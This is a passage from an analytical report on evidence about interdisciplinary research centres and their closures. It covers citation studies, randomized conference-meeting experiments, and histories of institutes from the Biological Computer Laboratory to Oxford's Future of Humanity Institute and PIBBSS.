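where d is the distance between the two topics and p₁ and p₂ are their shares of the paper. The sum counts each pair twice, once in each order, so for a paper with only two topics it is 2 × d × p₁ × p₂. The numbers for these three papers are invented:

| Paper | Shares | Distance | Evenness | Combined diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
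| Fish stocks and ocean currents | 50% and 50% | 0.3 | 1.00 | 2 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15 |
| Fish stocks and a little tax law | 90% and 10% | 0.9 | 0.47 | 2 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 ≈ 0.16 |
| Fish stocks and tax law | 50% and 50% | 0.9 | 1.00 | 2 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.45 |

The first two papers get almost the same score for different reasons. One mixes neighbouring topics thoroughly, and the other adds a pinch of something remote. Something similar happened with the real papers, which Hackett and colleagues had expected to score higher if they came from a centre:

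| Average per paper | Synthesis centres | Other papers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of topics | 6.75 | 6.18 |
| Evenness | 0.855 | 0.812 |
| Distance between topics | 0.417 | 0.461 |
| Combined diversity | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Citations by 2013 | 82.7 | 42.9 |
| Share among the 5% most cited | 12.7% | 5.9% |

The centres' papers covered slightly more topics, and covered them more evenly, but the topics were more closely related, so the combined score was the same. The groups joined neighbouring parts of ecology and evolution. Santa Fe's founders had wider combinations in mind when they invited physicists and archaeologists to the same workshop.

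The difference in citations is large, and one famous paper explains little of it. Even if all 16,000 citations of the Costanza paper had come by 2013, which they surely hadn't, they would have added only about 10 to the centres' average of 82.7. The share of papers among the most cited 5% is also more than twice as high for the centres, and no single paper could produce that.

The centres' papers also listed more institutions and had longer reference lists, both of which are associated with more citations. After Hackett and colleagues adjusted for these factors and for journal, year, main topic and number of authors, the centres' papers still had about two-thirds more citations. A comparison with a smaller, matched set of other papers gave similar results.

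Diversity did not explain the advantage, because more diverse papers had fewer citations on all seven of their measures, other things being equal. Hackett and colleagues call the relation strong, but they estimate that each extra topic goes with only about 2.5% fewer citations, so covering half a topic more would have reduced the centres' citations very little. Larivière and Gingras (2009), in *On the relationship between interdisciplinarity and scientific impact*, had measured interdisciplinarity differently, as the share of a paper's references that go to journals in other disciplines. Among all the papers from 2000 in a large database, they found no clear overall relation with citations, but very disciplinary and very interdisciplinary papers were cited less.

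This complicates the usual argument for interdisciplinary institutes, that new combinations of ideas make research more influential. Hackett and colleagues point out that citations may undervalue such combinations. A paper that joins two fields may at first have no natural readership in either, and the newest papers had hardly any time to gain one before the citation count stopped in 2013.

They attribute the remaining advantage to something they did not measure about the centres, possibly the trust and energy that build up when people meet in person. Better scientists or the type of paper could also explain it. Synthesis groups combine the results of many earlier studies, and researchers tend to cite an overview more than a single field study. The centres' overviews were also unusually large. Hackett and colleagues cite a finding that meta-analyses from synthesis groups, which pool the statistics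 of earlier studies, had twice as many authors and covered 1.6 times as many species as other meta-analyses. A better test would compare the centres' overviews with other overviews.

Hampton and Parker were among the study's twelve authors, as was Todd Vision, who had supervised a postdoctoral fellow at NESCent. All twelve declared no competing interests. They did publish results that contradicted their own hypotheses, and anyone can check the data.

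### Before and after at the mathematical biology centre

The National Institute for Mathematical and Biological Synthesis (NIMBioS), at the University of Tennessee, has brought mathematicians and biologists together since 2008. In *Impacts of an Interdisciplinary Research Center on Participant Publication and Collaboration Activities* (2013), Pamela Bishop, who worked at NIMBioS, followed 46 professors from six groups that began in 2009. She compared the number of papers they published in 2007–2008 and 2010–2011, adjusting for factors such as gender, tenure and year of PhD. Comparing the same people before and after they joined removes fixed differences between participants and other scientists.

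The professors published no more than before, but they had 40% more co-authors, from 45% more institutions and 21% more countries. They published in the same number of fields, though the share of their articles in mathematical and computational biology rose from 5% to 9%. The journal version, *Impacts of an interdisciplinary research center on participant publication and collaboration patterns* (Bishop, Huck and colleagues, 2014), describes a moderate positive effect on publishing in new fields. Bishop also interviewed six of the professors whose habits had changed most. They credited good leadership, a friendly atmosphere, splitting into smaller teams and meeting people they would not otherwise have worked with.

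Bishop did not use a comparison group and left that to future research. Scientists in general have been writing with more co-authors. Gross, Bishop and Poppenwimer (2020), in *Whither ecological team science*, sampled articles in the journal *Ecology* and found an average of 2.15 authors in 1999, 3.87 in 2009 and 4.65 in 2019. That is growth of 2% to 6% a year, or very roughly 6% to 19% over the three years between Bishop's two periods. If the professors' co-author numbers followed the same trend, it would explain only part of the 40%.

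The rest may be almost automatic. When a dozen people write a paper together, each gains up to eleven co-authors whether or not the group achieves anything new. Bishop also left out members who had quit, so the sample consists of people for whom the arrangement worked at least tolerably well. The number of papers, which would not have risen automatically, did not increase. That is not necessarily a failure, since the groups were supposed to write different papers, not more of them.

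By 2020 NIMBioS had supported more than fifty groups, which had written over 300 papers. Gross and colleagues found that about half of the groups had produced the vast majority of these papers.

### What happened when the federal grants ended

The NSF paid for these centres on fixed terms and did not renew the grants beyond them, however well the centres did.

| Centre | Core government grant | What followed |
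|---|---|---|
| NCEAS, California | 1995 to about 2012 | Continues with money from foundations, the state and separate project grants |
| Australian Centre for Ecological Analysis and Synthesis | 2010 to 2014 | Closed |
| NESCent, North Carolina | 2004 to 2015, $40 million | Closed; nearby universities fund a smaller centre for evolutionary medicine |
| NIMBioS, Tennessee | 2008 to 2021, about $34 million | Continues with fees, new grants and university support |

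Sources disagree on when the ecology centre's NSF money ended. Baron and colleagues give 2010, but NCEAS counts 17 years of support from 1995, which would put the end at about 2012. Oikos' *It's the end of NCEAS as we know it*, a blog post from May 2011, predicted that the centre would wind down within a year or so, which fits the later date. About half of the centre's money came from its host university at the time, so it had another source of funding.

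To survive, NCEAS moved towards applied questions that foundations and conservation groups would pay for. Its scientists now produce a yearly index of ocean health and map invasive plants for a nature reserve. More than 11,000 people from 75 countries have come through the centre, according to the *Santa Barbara Independent* article *One of Santa Barbara's Best Kept Scientific Secrets Turns 30* (2025). Many of the centres modelled on it did not outlast their NSF funding. Ben Halpern, the director of NCEAS, recalled that he had to raise his own salary as a research scientist there.

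NESCent did not continue in a similar way. Duke Today's *Evolutionary Study Center Grant Renewed* (2010) reported a five-year, $25 million renewal, but NESCent (2015) announced that it would close that June and leave its digital records to Duke University's libraries. Its most useful legacy may be Dryad, an online archive it helped to start, where scientists deposit the data behind their papers. Dryad outlived the centre, and Hackett and colleagues deposited the data for their own study there.

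NIMBioS lost its core grant in 2021. NIMBioS's *Impact* lists more than 450 projects and 1,100 articles up to then, and says the institute now depends on selling its expertise and, above all, on helping affiliated researchers apply for grants. In 2025 it had an interim director and was asking its community what its future should be (NIMBioS, 2025). A year later it still had an interim director, but a paper from one of its working groups had won a prize, according to NIMBioS's *2026 Rollie Lamberson Research Award* (2026).

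Baron and her co-authors, most of whom had run such centres, argue that governments should fund them permanently, as they do telescopes and research ships. They have an obvious interest in this, but they also point out that a centre's focus often narrows when it replaces its core grant with money from many sources, because generally only governments pay for basic science. The Canadian Institute of Ecology and Evolution avoided dependence on a single grant by charging its member universities yearly fees, but it has a smaller budget and cannot offer long-term support for postdoctoral researchers. Santa Fe is a partial exception to the rule about basic science, since private donors have paid for theoretical research there for decades, though the institute has to persuade them to give every year.

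The centres in Australia and North Carolina closed because of budget decisions, and the centre with the longest record of highly cited work also had to find new money, so these events don't reflect badly on the centres' papers.

### The missing comparison with rejected proposals

All these studies share the weakness that the institutes chose their visitors. At the ecology centre, a board picked the best proposals, each from a scientist who had already recruited good colleagues. Synthesis centres also look for people who work well with others, and their staff often suggest changes to a group's membership. Adjusting for the number of authors or the journal does not correct for this, because the strengths that led the board to choose a group may also explain its 82.7 citations per paper. Adjusting for the journal could even hide part of a real effect, if the meetings helped a group publish in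 a better one.

A better test would compare proposals that narrowly won funding with those that narrowly lost. Suppose a board ranks 60 proposals and has money for 20. An evaluator would follow the researchers behind the proposals ranked 16th to 20th and 21st to 25th for ten years, counting all their papers and citations, not only those from the funded projects. If the two groups did equally well, the high citation counts would mostly reflect the board's good judgment. Hackett, Hampton, Bishop and their co-authors did not make this comparison.

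Comparing accepted groups with rejected ones could make the centre look less useful than it is, because a rejected group may find money elsewhere and meet anyway. The comparison would also measure the combined effect of everything the centre provides, including travel money, staff and computing, whereas an experiment that assigns meetings at random can isolate the effect of the meeting.

The worst problem is chance. At NIMBioS about half of the groups wrote the vast majority of the papers. If that majority was 90%, each productive group wrote on average 1.8 times as many papers as the overall average, and each of the others wrote 0.2 times as many. With twenty groups on each side of the cut-off, one side could easily have more of the productive groups by chance, which could create a gap of a quarter of the average output even if the centre had no effect. An evaluator would need to combine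 many rounds of proposals, probably from several centres, and the centres would need to have kept their rejected proposals and the scores. The public inventory that NESCent planned for its archive at Duke covers the projects it supported.

At Santa Fe the method would suit the postdoctoral fellowships better than the working groups, because fellowship applicants compete and the institute presumably keeps a shortlist. The institute has 21 fellows who stay for up to three years, so it appoints at least seven a year. Ten years of records would cover at least seventy fellows, but only those who barely got in would be useful for the comparison.

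## Comparison groups and experiments on crossing disciplines

Interviews can explain how a collaboration works, but they are the weakest way to find out what caused it. Comparing mixed teams with single-field teams is somewhat better, though stronger scientists may be more likely to join mixed teams. Following the same scientists from year to year removes that problem, as long as their ability stays constant. The best method is to choose at random who meets. Researchers have used all four methods to study interdisciplinary work, though not at the Santa Fe Institute, and the experiments have covered only very short encounters.

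### Mixed papers, citations and careers

Italian law assigns every university professor to exactly one of 370 fields, so a paper's author list is enough to identify a team from more than one field. Abramo, D'Angelo and Di Costa (2017), in *Do interdisciplinary research teams deliver higher gains to science?*, studied 71,633 scientific publications from 2004 to 2008 and counted their citations through 2015. They chose 110 pairs of fields whose professors often work together. For each pair, they compared the joint papers with papers by professors of the first field that included no professor from any other field.

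In 75 of the 110 pairs, citations did not differ significantly. Joint papers were cited significantly more in 30 pairs and significantly less in five. At the customary 5% threshold, chance alone would produce five or six differences, so mixing fields seems to go with more citations in some subjects, but not in most. Even the 30 favourable cases are hard to interpret, because the test did not adjust for team size or the quality of the professors. In 93 of the 110 pairs, the two fields belonged to one broad area, such as two branches of medicine. The combinations that the Santa Fe founders wanted, such as physics with archaeology, are much rarer.

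Leahey, Beckman and Stanko (2015), in *Prominent but Less Productive*, instead followed 854 individual scientists at 52 American research centres that universities run with industry. They scored the mix of subjects in the bibliographies of the roughly 32,000 articles these scientists had published by 2005, using the measure of combined diversity that Hackett and his colleagues later applied to papers from the ecology and evolution centres. The average score was 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1.

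Scientists whose work was more interdisciplinary published less but were cited more. Leahey and her co-authors predicted 26 articles and 253 citations for a scientist at the 20th percentile of interdisciplinarity, and 24 articles and 297 citations for one at the 80th. The pattern also held within careers. Scientists published fewer articles in years when their work was more interdisciplinary than usual, so the shortfall can't be due only to weaker scientists choosing this kind of work. The net effect on citations is less clear. When the researchers accounted for the citations lost by publishing fewer articles, the total effect was slightly negative, which is hard to reconcile with the predicted totals.

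By contrast, Hackett's group found that more diverse papers had fewer citations. The group measured diversity by the topics in a paper's title, abstract and keywords, while Leahey and colleagues measured it by the paper's references. A paper can draw on many subjects and still be about one that a single group of readers cares about. That may be the safest way to cross disciplines and could explain why the results differ, but this is only a guess. The studies also covered different subjects, and Abramo and colleagues blame much of the disagreement in this literature on researchers using different measures.

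The reason for the lower output is better established. The delay seems to come while people learn each other's subjects, and teams that had worked together before lost less output. Reviewers don't seem to be the obstacle. Among 711 articles in two journals, the interdisciplinary ones did not spend longer under review, and among unpublished manuscripts, those that later appeared in print were more interdisciplinary than the rest. Scientists who wrote separate papers in separate fields published more than others, so the lower output comes from combining distant subjects in one paper.

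In an essay on this research, Leahey describes interviews with humanities scholars whom the Mellon Foundation had paid to train in a second field. Almost 80% of them agreed that interdisciplinary work takes longer. One had nightmares for years that specialists in Jewish history would dismiss the work as a Russianist's, and that Russianists would dismiss it as a Jewish historian's. These scholars had generous support and many worked alone, so interdisciplinary work can be difficult even without funding shortages or the problems of working in a team.

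The risk is greater for people at the start of a career. In *Slow convergence*, Berkes, Marion and colleagues (2024) traced 154,021 people who received PhDs in biomedical fields between 1970 and 2013. They measured interdisciplinarity as the share of a paper's references that fall outside its main discipline, and they counted a career as over when someone published nothing for five years. Half of the most interdisciplinary 1% had stopped publishing within about eight years, while half of the moderately interdisciplinary researchers took more than twenty years to stop. The least interdisciplinary quarter also stopped sooner than the moderate group.

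This is a simple comparison of groups, and leaving research isn't always a failure. A biologist who learned to program may have left for a better-paid job in industry. Still, the finding fits what young complexity scientists told Li Vigni about how hard it was to find permanent posts. Among researchers who stayed in research, those who began above the median in interdisciplinarity became less interdisciplinary over the years, especially the first few, while those who began below it became more so. An institute that relies mainly on external faculty with secure jobs elsewhere is therefore asking people to cross disciplines when it is least risky for their careers, but its postdoctoral fellows are in a much worse position.

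Berkes and colleagues also found that interdisciplinary papers were less likely to be flops, which they defined as papers with 11 citations or fewer, about a quarter of the total. They compared papers by the same author, so differences in talent between authors can't explain the result. However, about two-thirds of the effect came from the gap between papers with no outside references and papers with at least a few, so a little breadth seems to provide most of the benefit.

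This doesn't necessarily contradict the evidence from Leahey and colleagues, who concluded that interdisciplinary scientists have more hits and more flops. They found that citations varied more from paper to paper, with a standard deviation of 30.4 for a scientist's more interdisciplinary papers and 24.2 for the rest. A few extra hits would be enough to cause that difference, even with no increase in flops.

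### What a centre adds for its members

Interviews again supply the hypotheses. Mäkinen, Evans and McFarland (2019), in *The Patterning of Collaborative Behavior and Knowledge Culminations in Interdisciplinary Research Centers*, conducted 53 interviews at three centres of one American university. Members said it mattered whether the centre's mission matched their own research, how the building was laid out, and who led the projects and divided up the tasks. Those who couldn't see how their work related to the centre were less motivated to join in, which is a warning to any institute with a mission as broad as "complex systems". But the researchers interviewed only active members, chosen partly on the recommendation of the centres' directors, so the sample excluded people who had left in frustration.

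Biancani, Dahlander and colleagues (2018), in *Superstars in the making?*, used records of Stanford University faculty from 1993 to 2014. They looked beyond publications to grants, inventions, teaching, prizes, media mentions and funding from various sources. They concluded that interdisciplinary centres recruit professors who are already productive and then increase their activity further across a broad range of these outcomes. This increase was larger than the increase associated with belonging to a department or holding a joint or courtesy appointment in a second one.

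To separate the two effects, they measured a professor's affiliation in one year and the outcomes in the next. This shows that membership came first, but it can't rule out that centres are good at spotting people whose careers are already rising. If a centre recruits a professor whose application for a large grant is already under review, a grant awarded the next year will look like a benefit of joining. One year is also a short time for research that is supposed to open new fields. The result is still more informative than a comparison of members with non-members, and it covers outcomes, such as media attention, that an institute's donors probably care about.

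Leahey and colleagues tested one promised benefit of centres more directly, by comparing their scientists' papers from the five years before a centre's founding with those from the five years after. Interdisciplinary work reduced output as much after the founding as before, and it raised citations by no more. This doesn't contradict the Stanford result, which concerned how much members did overall, not whether crossing disciplines became easier for them. The centres in this sample also exist to do research that companies want, and probably few of them resembled Santa Fe. But if centres in general made it much easier to combine distant subjects, some sign of it should have appeared here.

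### Assigned conversations at the Scialog conferences

Geoffrey West's work on metabolism began when an administrator in Santa Fe introduced him to two ecologists. An experiment can imitate such an introduction by having an organizer decide who talks to whom.

The Research Corporation for Science Advancement, a private American foundation, runs the Scialog conferences. It invites about fifty early-career scientists for three days and assigns them to discussion groups. At the end, they form teams of two to four and write proposals, some of which the foundation funds. *Catalyzing collaborations* (Zajdela, Huynh and colleagues, 2021) analysed four conferences from 2015 to 2018, with 254 participants and 4,897 possible pairs. Pairs who wrote a proposal together had spent 63% more time in conversation than pairs who did not, after adjusting for group size. The difference was equivalent to an extra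 15 minutes in a group of four.

A computer program had assigned the groups, mixing people with different methods and disciplines and few existing connections. Because the assignment wasn't random, the pairs it put together might have been promising anyway. For one conference, the researchers reconstructed 2,500 other timetables that the program had rated about as highly and that the organizers could have used instead. If conversation made no difference, the pairs who later collaborated should have had about as much time together in the unused timetables as in the real one. They would have had less in more than 99% of them.

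The effect was large for strangers. Among 984 pairs of them, about 15% of those who shared a small-group session wrote a proposal together, 8.7 times the rate of 1.7% among those who could have shared one under another timetable but didn't. However, the participants had come to find partners and had to choose them within three days, so they turned to people they had just met. Neither time spent in conversation nor prior acquaintance affected whether a proposal won funding.

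The newest study is Zajdela and Landry (2026), *Higher-order interactions at scientific conferences influence team formation*. Zajdela now has a post at the Santa Fe Institute as well as at Princeton. They tested whether three people need to talk as a trio or whether separate conversations in pairs are enough. Trios who spent half an hour together in a group of three had 22 times the odds of a joint proposal compared with trios who never met. When only two of the three had met, a comparable amount of conversation went with 2.4 times the odds. The chance of teaming up was still small after the half hour, at about one in 900 in their model, compared with about one in 20,000 for three people who never met. The estimates depend on only 52 trios who collaborated, and the two researchers say that this analysis, unlike the earlier one, is not evidence of cause.

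### Random rooms at Harvard

The cleanest design comes from Harvard Medical School. In early 2012 the school offered up to $800,000 for new uses of medical imaging and required prospective applicants to attend one of three evening meetings. Boudreau, Brady and colleagues (2017), in *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, randomly assigned the 402 participants to rooms of about thirty to forty people. For 90 minutes, participants took turns presenting posters of their ideas and viewing other people's. Applications were due five weeks later.

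Of about 6,700 pairs who had been in the same room, 19 applied together, or 0.28%. Of about 20,000 pairs who had attended on the same evening but in different rooms, 33 did, or 0.16%. The same-room rate was therefore about 75% higher. At the different-room rate, about 11 of the same-room pairs would have applied together, so the estimated effect is about eight extra applications. The evidence is only suggestive, because although Boudreau and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 4% to 112% for the increase, the effect in the simplest version of their analysis is significant only at the 10% level, which means that a 95% interval should include zero.

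Their figures also allow a split between pairs who worked in the same clinical area, such as neurology or cancer, and pairs who did not. The numbers of pairs in this table are approximate:

| | Same room | Different rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Same clinical area | 11 of 820 pairs (1.3%) | 9 of 2,400 pairs (0.4%) |
| Different clinical areas | 8 of 5,900 pairs (0.14%) | 24 of 17,600 pairs (0.14%) |

Only pairs in the same clinical area gained from sharing a room. People from different disciplines, such as a neurologist and a physicist who scans brains, can share a clinical area. But pairs of one imaging specialist and one clinician, the combination the grant programme most needed, gained no more than other pairs. Reviewers also gave similar scores to applications from same-room pairs and to others.

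These people all worked for Harvard or its hospitals, within a few miles of each other, and could look each other up in an online directory. A meeting in New Mexico with a colleague from Chile may well have a larger effect, because the two have fewer other chances to meet. Among the Harvard group, having already written a paper together raised the chance of a joint application by about 12 percentage points, roughly a hundred times the effect of sharing a room.

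### Six years after the meeting

In *Engineering serendipity* (2020), Lane, Ganguli and colleagues followed the Harvard participants' publications from 2013 to 2018. Electronic badges had recorded which participants stood face to face for at least a minute during the meetings. About a quarter of the badges failed, which left data on 306 scientists and 15,817 pairs.

Sharing a room led to more joint applications in 2012 but, on average, had no detectable effect on joint papers. Same-room pairs wrote 0.007 fewer joint papers than other pairs, a difference well within the range of chance, and the average pair wrote only 0.03.

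Lane and her co-authors put more weight on their finding about pairs whose clinical areas partly overlapped. They estimate that talking led these pairs to write about 1.2 more joint papers. Pairs in exactly the same area who talked wrote about one fewer paper. From this, the researchers argue that a good encounter needs some common ground but not too much, because close rivals compete.

The idea is plausible, but these numbers support it only weakly. Only 1.9% of the pairs, about 300, had partly overlapping areas, and at most about 80 of those shared a room. The 95% interval for the estimated gain of 1.2 papers runs from −0.2 to 2.6. The size of the estimate also depends on a correction. Sharing a room raised the chance that two people talked by only about 13 percentage points, so to estimate the effect of talking, the method multiplies the difference between pairs who shared a room and pairs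 who didn't by nearly eight. Before this multiplication, the gain was about 0.2 papers per pair. For citations, the same correction gives an impossible estimate, that same-field pairs who talked cited each other −2.2 times.

The finding about ideas is easier to believe. The US National Library of Medicine labels medical papers with standard keywords, so Lane and colleagues could count how many keywords from one scientist's earlier papers appeared in the other's later papers. For pairs who already had a moderate number of keywords in common, the share that passed between them rose from about 4% to nearly 8% if they talked. That is about six new keywords per scientist, as many as a typical paper has. Pairs with very few or very many keywords in common gained little or nothing.

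This suggests that visitors may take ideas home even when they never write anything together, which a count of joint papers would not show. It also suggests that organizers should invite people who already have something in common. Crutchfield had reached the same conclusion at Santa Fe when he gave up trying to convert biologists and looked for ones who already liked theory.

### The distance to a durable result

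The studies with the best designs measure the smallest outcomes. This table ranks them roughly by how well they isolate a cause, best first.

| Study | What it compares | Main outcomes | Time covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boudreau and colleagues | Pairs in randomly assigned rooms | Joint grant applications | 5 weeks |
| Lane and colleagues | The same pairs | Joint papers, shared keywords, citations | Up to the sixth year after the meeting |
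| Zajdela and colleagues | Real and unused timetables | Joint proposals | 3 days |
| Leahey and colleagues | The same scientist in different years | Papers and citations | Careers up to 2005 |
| Biancani and colleagues | Membership in one year, outcomes in the next | Grants, papers, outreach, teaching | 1 year at a time |
| Berkes and colleagues | Careers of more and less interdisciplinary PhDs | Years of publishing | Up to four decades |
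| Abramo and colleagues | Mixed and single-field papers | Citations | 7 to 11 years |
| Mäkinen and colleagues | Interviews at three centres | Members' experiences | 2 years |

None of these studies measures whether a result survives independent tests or whether outsiders still rely on it ten years later. Citations are the nearest substitute, but a poor one, since the edge of chaos idea was widely cited. The experiments also don't cover repeated visits over years among people who come to trust one another, which is most of what an institute offers. A 90-minute poster session might have almost no lasting effect while a series of month-long stays has a large one, or most of the effect might come from the first meeting.

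A direct experiment on durable results would be nearly impossible because such results are so rare. Suppose one group of scientists in fifty produces a durable result if its members work from home, and meeting at an institute doubles this to one in 25. To have an 80% chance of detecting even an effect this large by the usual statistical standard, an experimenter would need about 1,140 groups that meet and as many that do not, and would then have to wait ten years. By comparison, the mathematical biology centre in Tennessee supported a little over fifty groups in its first twelve years.

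Evaluators therefore have to assess each step from conversation to durable result separately. The evidence is fairly good that an arranged conversation makes two scientists more likely to start something together, at least when funding is available and they share interests. The evidence that they finish it is weak, since the only long follow-up of a randomized meeting found no average gain in joint papers. No experimental evidence shows whether joint papers lead to durable results. Someone could soon begin to study this at modest cost. The earliest Scialog conferences that Zajdela and colleagues analysed took place in 2015, the foundation recorded who sat with whom and who applied together, and the researchers already planned to track the participants' later joint publications.

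## Case histories: earlier institutes that closed and the first ones for AI alignment

Histories of whole institutes cover decades, unlike the experiments on collaboration. They are weak evidence about causes, because any two institutes differ in many ways and historians mostly choose the famous ones. But they show who had the power to end the work and what happened to the people and ideas afterwards.

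### Von Foerster's laboratory at Illinois

Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian physicist at the University of Illinois, began as a specialist in vacuum tubes. He moved into cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things, after joining a series of conferences on the subject, according to *Von Foerster made Illinois a cybernetics "nerve center"*. In 1958 he opened the Biological Computer Laboratory with Pentagon money. Its members studied how living things process information and tried to build machines on the same principles. They produced some of the earliest parallel computers, which do many calculations at once, according to the University of Illinois Distributed Museum.

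The laboratory was a division of the Department of Electrical Engineering, but it hired from well outside engineering. Müller (2000), in *A Brief History of the BCL*, notes that W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist who wrote a classic textbook of cybernetics, held a professorship there until 1972. The laboratory's money came from 25 grants over its lifetime. In the early 1970s the American military stopped paying for research without a clear military use, and von Foerster could not find enough other sponsors. *Of Phantom Limbs and Foreign Bodies* (Open Humanities Press, 2013) dates the shutdown to the summer of 1975, though the university's museum gives 1976. Von Foerster was 63 and did not want to retire, and his wife compared him in a letter to an amputee.

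Nobody took over the laboratory, but its visitors took some of its ideas elsewhere. In 1970 the Chilean biologist Humberto Maturana wrote a report there on the biology of cognition, which grew into the theory of autopoiesis. The theory holds that a living thing is a system that continually produces its own parts. Sociologists and artificial life researchers still use it. It passes the test of outside use much more easily than the test of independent checks, because nobody has agreed on an experiment that could refute it.

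### Social Relations at Harvard

The Santa Fe founders wanted endowed chairs and a school that granted PhDs. Harvard had given both to an interdisciplinary venture, the Department of Social Relations, which it created in 1946. According to Harvard's Department of Psychology, the new department combined sociology and social anthropology with social, developmental and personality psychology, and left experimental psychology in a small separate department. The founders of Social Relations had just lived through a war that historians, economists and political scientists were struggling to explain, according to New Humanist's *Book review* of a recent history of the department.

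The department taught for three years before anyone studied how its parts fitted together. The Harvard Crimson's *Social Relations Dept. Will Study Its Program* (1949) reports that the chairman, the sociologist Talcott Parsons, would lead the first such study, with two visiting professors and support from the Carnegie Corporation. The study produced *Toward a General Theory of Action* (1951), a set of categories that was meant to serve all the department's fields but never became their common language.

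Some of the people The Harvard Crimson interviewed decades later said that Harvard's Department of Social Relations was already giving tenure for achievements in single fields by the 1950s. The sociologists left in 1970, and in 1972 Harvard merged the rest of the department with the experimental psychologists. The psychologist George Goethals, who had spent most of his career in the department, saw no malice or conspiracy in this. The pressure probably came from outside Harvard, because a student with a doctorate in social relations had to look for work in departments of sociology, psychology or anthropology.

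This history weakens the idea that the Santa Fe Institute would have found its great synthesis if it had raised $250 million. Harvard's department had permanent professors, students and the backing of a rich university, but it split along the lines of the old disciplines within 26 years.

Its best results were narrow, as Santa Fe's were. In the 1960s Stanley Milgram, who had earned his doctorate in the department and returned to teach there, asked people in the Midwest to get a folder to a stranger in Massachusetts by passing it only to acquaintances. The folders that arrived had typically gone through about five people. In 2003 Peter Dodds, Roby Muhamad and Duncan Watts repeated the experiment by e-mail with more than 60,000 people and estimated that a typical chain would need five to seven steps. The exact figure is uncertain because most chains in both studies died out, but researchers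 have kept using the method.

### The Future of Humanity Institute

The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005. Its main subject became existential risk, meaning threats that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Anders Sandberg, who worked there from 2006, writes in the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), that the staff came from philosophy, computer science, mathematics, economics and other fields. He warns that his account is not unbiased.

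James Martin, a computing entrepreneur, provided the first money, which was meant to last three years. His school at Oxford gave £1.3 million for 2006 to 2012, or roughly £200,000 a year, enough for a handful of people. They took on paid projects that interested them less, including one on the ethics of improving human abilities and later one on risk for the insurer Amlin. That changed after Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* became a bestseller in 2014. In 2018 Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, two American philanthropies, promised up to £13.3 million, the largest donation in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. The Oxford Martin School (2018) said that £6 million was a firm commitment and the rest was for recruiting staff. Just before the pandemic the institute had about 40 staff.

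The faculty then froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020, so much of the grant remained unspent. Researchers left as their contracts ended. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and on 16 April 2024 the institute closed.

The Future of Humanity Institute probably closed both because the university's bureaucracy obstructed it and because it handled relations with the university badly. Sandberg blames "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy" and reports that releasing one small, already approved grant took 308 emails. The institute also found it nearly impossible to appoint senior staff from disciplines other than philosophy. Ough adds in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that in 2020 Jan Kulveit, who led the institute's Covid forecasting, could not expand the project with money a donor had offered because the university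 found the grant too complicated to accept. But a former manager, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, wrote that the institute kept suffering badly for being uncooperative. In 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young scholars, resigned with a letter saying that Bostrom put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Sandberg also concedes, in milder terms, that the institute handled those relations badly.

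The university has never explained the closure in detail. A spokesperson said only that Oxford regularly considers the best structures for its research, in a statement to The Oxford Times' *Oxford University close Elon Musk funded humanity institute*. In the student newspaper Cherwell's *Institute accused of 'eugenics on steroids' shut down by Oxford University*, the university thanked the research team but gave no explanation. In January 2023 Bostrom had published a racist email he wrote in 1996, along with an apology. The university suspended him, investigated and told him that August that it did not consider him a racist. Bostrom told Ough that when he asked, the university denied that the email had anything to do with the closure and said it lacked the capacity to manage the institute.

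Comparing the institute with its own largest team is more informative than either side's account. That team, which studied how governments and companies should manage AI, left Oxford in 2021 to escape the faculty's rules and became the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). GovAI is still growing, and its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes 2025 as its most productive year of research so far. The two groups had shared a building, a director and donors, so the difference in their hosts plausibly mattered a lot. But governments had also suddenly begun to care about the subject GovAI studied, which may explain some of its success. The faculty did not reject every such venture, since a similar but more conventional institute was still operating there when Ough wrote in November 2024.

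### How the Oxford institute's results have held up

FHI employed its researchers full time, so it can claim their work more clearly than the Santa Fe Institute can claim its visitors' work. Two of its ideas became basic to the study of AI risk. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so a very capable system need not have benevolent goals. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same means, such as acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off. Bostrom and his colleague Stuart Armstrong published these arguments in 2012 and 2013, and outsiders still rely on them. Nobody could test them on a capable AI system at the time, but researchers can now begin to.

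The institute also produced numbers that others could check. A programme it started in 2011 led to Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's famous estimate that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. The estimate did not hold up in 2016, when Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn looked at what individual workers do instead of at whole occupations and found an average of 9% across 21 countries.

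A more careful piece of reasoning came from Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall in 2019. They asked how likely it is that a natural disaster, such as an asteroid or a giant eruption, will end humanity in a given year. Our species has existed for about 200,000 years. If the yearly risk were 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would be

(1 − 1/14,000)^200,000 ≈ 0.0000006,

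or less than one in a million. If the risk were 1 in 87,000, the chance would be about 10%. The yearly risk is therefore almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. The weak point is that only a species that has survived can do this calculation, so survival is less surprising than it looks. The three researchers tried to correct for this, and the institute had worked on that kind of bias for years. If the bound holds, most of the danger comes from human activity.

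Sandberg advises imitators that long-term, unrestricted money is more valuable than a lot of money, and the unspent grant is good evidence for this. He also reports that the institute hired people on two- or three-year contracts and extended only about 30% of them. This let Bostrom take chances on unusual people, but it also meant the 2020 freeze could empty the institute within a few years without any dismissals.

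### PIBBSS, now Principles of Intelligence

Nora Ammann and a colleague who goes by TJ started PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) in 2021 to bring people from other fields into AI safety. It is the closest thing in alignment to Santa Fe's visitor model, though it is more structured. The organizers pair each fellow, usually someone with a PhD or close to it, with a mentor who already works on alignment. The fellow spends about three months on one project, writes reports at the start, middle and end that include a guess at why the project might fail, and presents the result at a public symposium.

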